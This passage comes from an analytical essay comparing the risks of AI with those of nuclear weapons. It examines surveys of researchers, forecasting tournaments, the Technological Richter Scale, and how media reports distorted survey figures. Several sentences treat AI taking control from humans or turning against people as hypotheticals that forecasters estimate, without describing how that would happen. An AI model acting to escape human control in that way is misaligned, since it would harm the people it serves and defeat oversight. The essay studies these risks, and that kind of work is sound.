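Academics are less open to the accusation that they are promoting a product, and some of the best known share the concern. Bengio has spent his career at universities, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. But others put more emphasis on how little anyone knows. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, finds self-improving AI plausible but argues that there are no clear frameworks even for thinking about its likely outcomes.

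The warnings therefore cannot be dismissed as marketing. But many of the people giving them have worked together, and they read the same research, so the warnings are less independent than one would assume from their number. Coxon said that many colleagues privately fear AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". If so, the public statements understate the concern inside the companies, but one former employee's impression is not enough to establish how many people hold that fear.

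### Attitudes in the wider field

In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* opened with "Experts agree". No list of signatures can support that claim, because the claim also covers experts who did not sign.

The largest survey of attitudes among AI researchers gives a different impression. University College London (UCL) ran it from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They found 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, invited a random sample of 99,516, and analyzed 4,260 responses. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analyzed are about 4% of the invitations, which is the figure Grace of AI Impacts has quoted.

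Of these researchers, 54% expected more benefits than risks from AI, 33% expected them to be about equal and 9% expected more risks, according to Tech Brew. In a British government survey in 2023, 28% of the public expected more risks. When UCL asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% of the researchers who answered named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

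O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The results do show that extinction was not on most researchers' minds in 2024, contrary to what the warnings of a few famous people had suggested. But the 3% figure doesn't mean the other 97% thought the danger was small. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

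The results also depend on how the answers were coded. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI without mentioning extinction. Existential risk accounts for 3.4% of answers, alignment and control for 4.0%, superintelligent or sentient systems for 2.0%, and human disempowerment for 1.0%. An answer could receive up to three codes, so the share with at least one of these four lies between 4.0% and 10.4%. The top of that range would nearly equal malicious use, the largest single category. But other categories can be merged too, and almost a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

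Questions that mention catastrophe directly get more worried answers. In a smaller survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. MIT Sloan describes a study of 272 international experts who rated a range of AI risks and judged the catastrophic ones to be far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. Dietterich would say that such questions prompt respondents to think of catastrophe. Open questions may also miss dangers that people take seriously but rarely think about. For example, most homeowners would not name fire as their greatest worry, but they still buy insurance against it.

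The answers on benefits and risks don't settle the matter either. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

Interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 are closer to the subject of *Pacing the Frontier*. The researchers came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample was too small to give a percentage for the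 field, and it was not randomly chosen. Even in a random sample, 20 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share from about 59% to 93%.

The company employees who signed in July 2026 may therefore be more worried than AI researchers in general, but the difference has several possible explanations. UCL's respondents answered two years earlier, before the first models trained to reason at length, and 77% of them worked at universities or research organizations. Karanam found that where respondents worked made no difference to how often they named existential risk, although UCL's industry group included many people outside the few companies that build the most advanced models. Separating the effects of date, employer and wording would require asking a random sample of researchers, inside and outside those companies, whether they agree or disagree with the text of *Pacing the Frontier*.

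## What "comparable to nuclear weapons" can mean

Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons could be talking about at least five different things.

| Sense | Question |
|---|---|
| Deaths | How many people could the worst event kill? |
| Probability | How likely is an event that bad? |
| Historical importance | How much does the technology change the course of history? |
| Strategic power | How far can its owners deter or coerce other countries? |
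| Governance | Does it need inspections, export controls or treaties like those for nuclear weapons? |

A technology can match nuclear weapons in one sense and fall far short in another. An engineered virus might kill as many people as a nuclear war, but it gives its owner little strategic power, because the owner can't stop it from spreading back home. Electricity changed history at least as much as the atomic bomb did, but no country has used it to deter an invasion. Enriching uranium for power stations requires much the same inspections as enriching it for bombs, because the same machines can do both, but reactor fuel cannot destroy a city. How many people an event would kill is also separate from how likely it is. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs would probably kill more people than any nuclear war, but one that size hits the Earth only about once in 100 million years.

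The same distinctions apply to AI. Sam Altman's call for "something like an IAEA" was about governance, and Dario Amodei's remark about chips and North Korea was about strategic power. A person could agree with both and still think that AI will never kill people on the scale of a nuclear war. AI might match nuclear weapons in strategic power without killing anyone. If it let one country track all of a rival's missile submarines, the rival could no longer count on being able to strike back. In *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 34 forecasters put the chance at 30%.

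### AI inside nuclear command systems

People often confuse these comparisons with a sixth subject, the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the armed forces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), a joint project with Metaculus, describes growing opportunities and falling barriers to using AI in these systems. This use matters a great deal for the risk of nuclear war, but AI could make nuclear weapons more or less dangerous without resembling them.

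A 1983 incident shows the difference. A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for a handful of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the warning, the faulty system could have helped start a nuclear war, yet nobody would conclude that warning satellites are comparable to nuclear weapons.

### How many deaths count

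Studies of AI risk use very different thresholds for a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on the study of 272 experts that MIT Sloan also described. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so an outcome could qualify without being anything like a nuclear war.

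LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, uses a much higher threshold. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that panelists in the ninth wave considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, either from any source or directly caused by AI. The next table compares these thresholds with the nuclear figures given earlier.

| Event or threshold | Deaths |
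|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | About 110,000 to 210,000 |
| Catastrophic outcome in the study of 272 experts | More than 1 million, unless it qualifies in another way |
| Catastrophe in the 2026 survey of national security professionals | At least 10 million |
| US–Russian nuclear war, direct deaths only (model) | About 360 million |
| Catastrophe in LEAP | More than 10% of humanity, or about 830 million |
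| US–Russian nuclear war, including famine (model) | More than 5 billion |

A disaster that killed two million people would kill far more than both atomic bombings combined, but less than a hundredth as many as a nuclear war. Even an all-out nuclear war might not meet LEAP's threshold. Direct deaths in the model come to about 4% of humanity, so whether the war meets the threshold depends on deaths from famine, the part of the estimate that scientists dispute most.

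### What language researchers agreed to in 2022

The best-known figure for the comparison is the 36% that Bove reported in *Fortune*. It comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT.

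Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each of a series of statements. The one about nuclear war described it as "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could lead to a catastrophe this century, one "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". There was no neutral option, and the instructions told anyone with even a slight preference to choose the weak answer on that side. People could also say that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little, but the published percentages exclude those answers.

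Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's leading venues in the previous three years. The main results cover this group, 36% of whom agreed or weakly agreed with the statement. The group was about 5% of the 6,323 people who met the publication requirement. More than a third of the group had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. A random sample of 327 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but this sample was not random, so the true figure for the field could be further from 36%.

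Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree. The average guess was 37%, almost exactly the result that later made headlines.

#### The objections

The statement drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many researchers were seriously concerned about harm from AI. That is probably right, but it doesn't make 36% too low as an answer to the question they asked, because people who accept a lesser danger but not one as bad as nuclear war should disagree with the statement.

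Other respondents objected to the word "decisions". They argued that people are behind everything an AI system does, because people choose its training data, its design and where to use it. Someone with this view could expect AI to contribute to a catastrophe and still disagree with the statement.

The scale of the disaster is also vague. "As bad as" need not refer to deaths, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship might qualify. Respondents who thought of deaths had to supply their own figure for a nuclear war. The model-based estimate of more than five billion deaths appeared in August 2022, after the survey had closed. People who pictured 100 million deaths had a much lower threshold in mind than people who pictured the end of civilization.

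#### Catastrophe and benefit together

Most respondents (87%) agreed that future research on language technology would have a positive impact on the world overall, and 23% of respondents held this view while also thinking a catastrophe plausible. Most of the 36% who thought a catastrophe plausible therefore expected their field to do more good than harm.

Michael and colleagues note that a person may hold both views because they think a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, or that the benefits are large enough to justify the risk. Some respondents may also have had different technologies in mind for each statement, because the one about benefits covered language research and the one about catastrophe covered all AI. People who expected a positive impact were less likely to think a catastrophe plausible (32%, compared with 60% of those who did not expect one).

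Respondents who believed in a nuclear-scale danger did not necessarily want nuclear-style governance. Only 41% of all respondents agreed that governments should regulate language technology, though Michael and colleagues meant the statement to cover any regulation at all.

#### Why agreement is not a forecast

Agreeing that something is plausible doesn't commit anyone to a probability. One person may call a 1% chance plausible, while another may reserve the word for chances above 20%. The same 36% agreement could therefore come from groups with very different average estimates. To use invented numbers, if everyone who agreed gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance and everyone else gave it 0.1%, the average would be about 0.8%. If those estimates were 30% and 5%, the average would be 14%.

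Michael and colleagues list "plausible" among the vague terms in their survey. They suggest reading the answers as a mix of belief and signaling, since a respondent may agree with a statement partly to take sides in a familiar argument.

An all-out nuclear war started by an AI error would also satisfy the statement. For example, a machine learning system that screens satellite data could report an attack that isn't happening and automatically launch missiles, and the other side could respond with its full arsenal. If human leaders gave the order after a false report from the machine, respondents could disagree about whose decision it was, but many would still count it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists "Nuclear war provoked by AI monitoring" among its examples of AI catastrophes.

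Anyone who agreed with the statement for this reason was worried about nuclear weapons in particular, and might have disagreed if no such weapons existed. Their answer is about AI inside nuclear command systems, not about whether AI is dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are. The survey had no question about what kind of catastrophe respondents had in mind, so nobody knows how many agreed for this reason. The statement also doesn't mention AGI.

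### How "plausible" became "fear"

The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" comes from the short label that Michael and colleagues gave the statement in their charts, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". Respondents saw only the full statement, which doesn't contain the phrase.

Early coverage stayed fairly close to the paper. In *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, a September article for the science site IFLScience, Felton (2022) kept the word "plausible" and reported the objections to the wording. But Felton presented the answers as views about AGI and wrote of "humanity's destruction", which is worse than most models of nuclear war predict.

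The figure reached a much larger audience through Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly collection of AI statistics. Its chart used the short labels in place of the full statements. The accompanying text says "only 36% feel that AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", where "only" contrasts the figure with the 73% who thought AI could soon transform society. This wording omits "plausible", "this century" and the explanation of what counted as nuclear-level.

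News outlets then worked from the Stanford report:

- Bove had the 36% "warning" of a catastrophe, and put the chart label in quotation marks as if the researchers had used it. The article also credits the survey to Stanford, although the team came from New York University, the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins.
- Fox News wrote that 36% of the research community "said" AI decisions could cause such a catastrophe, which is close to the label.
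- Common Dreams wrote that they "worry" about it.
- In *The Jerusalem Post*, scientists "fear" it, according to the headline of Reich, in *1/3rd of scientists fear AI decisions could spark nuclear-level disaster*.

Atlas VPN, a seller of privacy software, made the largest change when it promoted the figure to the press. In a version published by the business technology site IT-Online, it called the respondents who had agreed "credible AI experts" and claimed they were convinced that AI "will cause" a disaster of this size this century. Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* combined this claim with a headline about fear.

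Headlines that say AI "will cause" a catastrophe, or that researchers "fear" one, misstate the survey in different ways. A researcher who gave the catastrophe a 2% chance could honestly agree with the original statement but would reject the claim that AI will cause one. The survey also didn't measure fear. Some respondents no doubt were afraid, but others may have agreed as calmly as a geologist agrees that a volcano could erupt this century. The headlines also don't convey that most of the people in the 36% expected their field to benefit the world.

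### The Technological Richter Scale

One measure of historical importance is the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. The statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed it in *On the Edge* (2024), and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its definition in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

Like the earthquake scale, Silver's scale is logarithmic, so each level stands for about ten times as much impact as the one below, and inventions at each level are about ten times rarer. A level 1 invention is only a passing thought in the shower, and a level 4 is something that at least one person pays for. A level 7, such as the credit card, is among the leading inventions of its decade. A level 8 is a candidate for technology of the century, such as electricity, automobiles or the internet.

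Level 9 is for the most important inventions of all time, including fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. Silver puts nuclear weapons there too, but calls them "something of an odd case". People in a country with nuclear protection may hardly notice any effect on their daily lives. He ranks them this high because, in terms of expected value, they were "the first invention that had the potential to destroy humanity". Level 10 is for technologies that change the fate of the planet, which would include AI that took control from humans.

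Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. If a war that kills five billion people had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented number) of happening each year, the expected toll would be five million deaths a year. That is several times the number of people who die on the world's roads each year, even though the actual toll would be zero in almost every year.

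Seismologists can measure how much the ground moves, but no such instrument exists for inventions, so it's unclear what a level 9 invention has ten times as much of as a level 8. People disagree even about familiar examples. Silver places blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, at level 7 and the microwave oven at level 6, but when Mowshowitz polled Twitter users on blockchain against several level 6 inventions, blockchain lost badly. If Silver can be a whole level off about a technology already in use, the position of nuclear weapons, which depends on something that hasn't happened, is at least as uncertain.

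### LEAP's answers for 2040

LEAP's panelists have used the scale twice to forecast AI's impact by the end of 2040, in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. Each panelist divided 100% among levels 5 to 10. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the full text of the question, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average answers from 2026.

| Level | Description in the question | Examples in the question | Experts | Superforecasters |
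|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Technology of the month, year or decade | Windshield wipers, VCR, credit cards, social media | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean was lower and barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely result grew from 38% to 53%. But 74% of those who took part twice stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

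Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of about 35%, compared with 32% in 2025. The probabilities for the two levels can be added because they are averages, not medians. If nuclear weapons belong at level 9, where Silver puts them, experts gave AI about a 35% chance of ranking at least as high by 2040.

But the experts didn't make that comparison. The question doesn't mention nuclear weapons at any level, and its examples for level 9 are all things that transformed everyday life. A panelist who had not read Silver's book could easily have placed nuclear weapons at a different level. The same answers imply a 70% chance that AI will rank at least as high as nuclear weapons if those belong at level 8, and an 11% chance if they belong at level 10.

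The 35% covers good outcomes as well as disasters, because the question is about the size of AI's "net impact". A cure for most diseases could put AI at level 9 as easily as a war could. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Silver puts the odds that a level 10 AI would turn out well at about even.

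The word "net" is also ambiguous. If AI cured most cancers and also caused a terrible war, panelists could add the two effects because both changed the world, or subtract one from the other because the harm offset the good. They had no instructions on which to do. The ambiguity won't be resolved later, because LEAP treats the question as inherently subjective and will never score the answers.

In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 73% agreed that AI could plausibly bring changes this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. LEAP's question uses the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, and its experts gave only about a 35% chance of that level or higher. The two results are compatible because LEAP's deadline is 60 years earlier, its experts come from more fields, and they gave probabilities rather than saying what was plausible.

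Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without reaching level 10 soon afterwards, because AI that powerful could probably help to build something smarter than people. But LEAP's experts thought AI was more than twice as likely to be at level 9 in 2040 as at level 10. Some of them may expect AI to transform the economy much as steam power did while people stay in charge. Others may agree with Mowshowitz that level 10 would follow level 9, but expect it to happen after 2040.

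### Whether potential effects belong on the scale

Silver ranks most inventions by what they have done and nuclear weapons by what they could do. LEAP's question is about AI "achieving" a level of impact by 2040, which most readers would take to mean effects that have happened by then. The 35% is therefore probably based on comparing AI's actual effects in 2040 with the potential effects of nuclear weapons.

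Applying the same rule to AI and nuclear weapons would tend to make AI look more important. If only actual effects count, nuclear weapons may drop to level 8 or lower, and the probability experts give to AI ranking at least as high rises to 70% or more. If potential effects also count, AI could reach level 9 by 2040 without having had such dramatic effects, as long as there was a serious chance that it would. The exception is for readers who think the power to destroy humanity deserves a 10, since AI would then have to meet a higher bar.

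LEAP's own answers give a rough idea of where AI would land on expected value, the rule that Silver used for nuclear weapons. Count a level 8 technology as 1 unit of impact, a level 9 as 10 and a level 10 as 100. Using the experts' probabilities, the expected impact of AI by 2040 is

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 13.8

Levels 5 to 7 add almost nothing. A level 9 technology scores 10 on this measure, so AI is at about level 9.1, slightly above Silver's position for nuclear weapons. The mean of the experts' levels was lower, at 8.06, because the step from 9 to 10 counts the same in a mean as the step from 7 to 8, but a hundred times as much in expected value.

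This result depends heavily on the 11% chance of level 10, which accounts for about four fifths of the total and is the outcome experts know least about. If they had given level 10 only 3% and moved the other 8 percentage points to the bottom of the scale, AI would come out at about 8.8. A few panelists with extreme views could shift the average that much. The calculation also assumes an exact factor of ten between levels, though Silver's scale is only roughly logarithmic.

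There is a good argument for including potential effects. A ranking that counted only actual effects would put nuclear weapons well below the automobile the day before a nuclear war and near the top the day after, even though the weapons had not changed.

But potential effects are much harder to rank, because they depend on probabilities that people dispute. Someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe will give it a high level. They can't then use that level as evidence that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, because they based it on their belief that AI is dangerous. Expectations about new technologies can also be badly wrong. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that people would one day have electricity "too cheap to meter". A ranking by potential would have put nuclear power near the top of the scale then, but few people would put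 it there today.

Some potential effects of nuclear weapons have already become actual ones, even though no country has used the weapons in war since 1945. Governments spend tens of billions of dollars a year on them, form alliances around them and have probably avoided some wars because of them. A ranking that counts these as actual effects and then adds the expected deaths from a future war must make clear that the second item covers only the war itself.

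Two rankings would be more useful than one. The first would cover actual effects, which historians could debate using evidence. The second would cover possible effects and state the size, probability and period of each. AI may already affect more people's daily lives than nuclear weapons do, since more than a billion people use it, but this is very weak evidence of how many people it could kill.

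## Comparing the probability of an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one

Researchers have estimated the probability of both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one, but most of these estimates can't be compared directly. A fair comparison needs the same death toll and period for both, and answers from the same people or from groups chosen in the same way. It also needs a rule for counting events with both causes, such as a nuclear war that begins when an AI system reports an attack that isn't happening.

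How a nuclear war set off by AI is classified can change the result of the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe this century is 2% from AI alone, 3% from nuclear weapons alone and 1% from a nuclear war that AI sets off. If the 1% counts under both headings, the risk is 3% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons, and adding the two overstates the total, which is 6%. If it counts only as nuclear, because nuclear weapons cause the deaths, the figures are 2% and 4%. If it counts only as AI, because AI started the war, both are 3%.

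### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to meeting these conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or threats to humanity in general. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters or specialists, and finally in mixed teams. They explained their reasoning in writing, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, so participants also predicted each other's answers.

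A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median answers:

| Event | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, superforecasters | AI, AI specialists | Nuclear, nuclear specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.8% | 5% | 3.4% |
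| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% | 3% | 0.55% |

The specialists' columns are a poor comparison because the AI and nuclear figures come from different people. Only 12 nuclear specialists answered the nuclear question, compared with 88 superforecasters (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The superforecasters are the only large group here that judged both dangers.

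The forecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecast by their median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate that extinction makes up about 18% of the catastrophe risk from AI and about 2% of the risk from nuclear weapons. This makes sense if a nuclear war would leave survivors in places far from the targets and the famine, while an AI system that had turned against people might keep killing until no one was left. The forecasters' view of which danger is more likely therefore depends on the death toll.

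The comparison also depends on the period. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI one by 2030, but only 2.5 times as likely by 2050. They treated nuclear war as a fairly steady danger, at roughly 0.05% a year, and AI as a danger that had barely begun. The specialists thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one by 2030, but less likely by 2050.

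The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about both dangers, especially AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change this. They suggest that participants looked for evidence for what they already thought, since it would be decades before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. Those forecasts also fit a sincere belief that AI is fairly safe now and will be very dangerous later, so they aren't strong evidence of bias.

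The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller second attempt, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, while the skeptics gave 0.12%, and again neither side changed its forecast much. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage.

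### Whether accurate forecasters saw less danger

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks, using the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on these questions gives no reason to trust the lower risk estimates over the higher ones. The superforecasters were about as accurate overall as the specialists were in their own fields.

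The 38 questions were a weak test of the ability to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which requires judging when a prediction of no change will be wrong. Many of them were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical participant.

The AI questions were an exception, because a great deal did change. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On three tests of AI ability and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while the specialists had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and it did so in July 2025.

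The specialists' more accurate forecasts of AI progress do not show that they were also right about the danger. Climate specialists expected faster change in their own field than the superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technology they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen.

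Still, the superforecasters who gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe expected AI to improve slowly. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would say by 2030 that AGI exists. A forecaster who now expects much more capable AI, and hasn't become more confident about controlling it, should give a higher probability of catastrophe than in 2022, though the tournament can't show how much higher.

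### LEAP's forecasts from 2026

The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, measured how much the pace of AI progress matters. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the tournament's threshold and asked for the chance of such a catastrophe in the panel's slow and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. The median expert answered:

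| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. That leaves about 5% for causes other than AI, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroids. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If AI's 2% risk with slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is between 6% and 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. These calculations from medians are only approximate, but they suggest that the experts did not expect faster AI progress to change the other risks much.

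On these figures AI is the larger danger if progress is rapid, and smaller than the other dangers combined if progress is slow. To see where it would overtake nuclear weapons, borrow the superforecasters' 4% from 2022 for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and treat every world without rapid progress as a slow one. If p is the chance of rapid progress, the chance of an AI catastrophe is

0.02 × (1 − p) + 0.10 × p

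The probability of an AI catastrophe reaches 4%, the same as for a nuclear one, when the probability of rapid AI progress (p) is 25%. Someone should therefore rank AI above nuclear war only if they think rapid progress is more likely than that. The calculation combines forecasts from two groups in different years, so the 25% is only illustrative. Even so, it shows that two people who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be can disagree about whether AI or nuclear weapons are the bigger threat, because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. LEAP's 23% for rapid progress can't be used for p, because it was an expected share of votes rather than a probability.

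Panelists mostly agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting. Someone who expects this could give a low estimate even if they think AI will become very capable.

### Why the MIT study's odds are so much higher

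In a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. This seems to contradict the forecast of LEAP's median expert, who gave an AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly.

Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". LEAP's threshold is hundreds of times as many deaths as the MIT study's, and an outcome could also meet the MIT threshold without killing anyone. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, and an extreme outcome in any of them counted as a catastrophe. On the severity scale from MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, a continent-wide infrastructure collapse is catastrophic even if nobody dies.

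LEAP's panel also gave much higher probabilities when the threshold was lower. Its ninth wave asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, similar to the MIT study's figures for its most severe risks. The comparison is loose because the two thresholds use the same $100 billion figure but different numbers of deaths. It is still good evidence that the two groups of experts disagree less than the figures of 21.5% and 1% suggest.

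Several other features of the MIT study also push its numbers up:

- The 21.5% assumes "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks. With practical and affordable measures, it falls to 12%. LEAP's panelists could allow for whatever precautions they expected.
- The study reports means, while LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is almost 11%.
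- Experts rated only the risks they had expertise in. People who specialize in a risk are likely to be unusually worried about it.
- For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. People who fill in such lists tend to drift toward equal shares, which here would be 20% for every level.

Someone with no idea what to expect could easily arrive at a number close to the highest in the study, although the experts weren't necessarily guessing.

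The risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added to give the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. A cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage might count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a result of competition between companies at once. The researchers did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 risks leads to a catastrophe.

The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and between rounds they could read one another's ratings and reasons and revise their own. But they were specialists in AI risk rather than practiced forecasters, and the researchers acknowledge that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do. The researchers also compare the results with earlier forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for a disaster hundreds of times as deadly as the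 one these experts rated.

News coverage left out most of this. Axios opened its report with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and gave the broader definition, which includes financial and political disasters, only further down. A reader who stopped after the first sentence would have mistaken the figure for the probability of mass death.

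### The AI Impacts extinction questions

The most widely quoted probability of an AI disaster is the 5% from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. They asked other respondents about only the next 100 years, and the median was also 5%.

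A third group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question about AI. A consistent forecaster could not give the narrower question a higher probability, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to that outcome. The survey assigned the versions at random, so the narrower wording raised respondents' estimates, perhaps because it described how the disaster would happen. An estimate of 5% could therefore easily have come out as 3% or 10% with different wording.

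The question also covers more than the extinction described in headlines. If AI systems took over every important decision and people could never regain power, that might count even if nobody died. No nuclear war would cause this, and the survey had no equivalent question about nuclear weapons. The 5% is evidence that many AI researchers take an extremely bad outcome seriously, but it doesn't establish whether they think AI is more or less likely than nuclear weapons to kill a given number of people.

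### One comparison at ten million deaths

Two recent surveys asked about catastrophes that kill at least 10 million people. Williams and colleagues asked nuclear specialists and superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would cause one before 2045. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked national security professionals for the chance that AI would cause one before 2050.

The nuclear study surveyed 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters. The median participant spent nine hours on its two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median specialist gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, the median superforecaster gave 1%, and a sample of the American public gave 10%.

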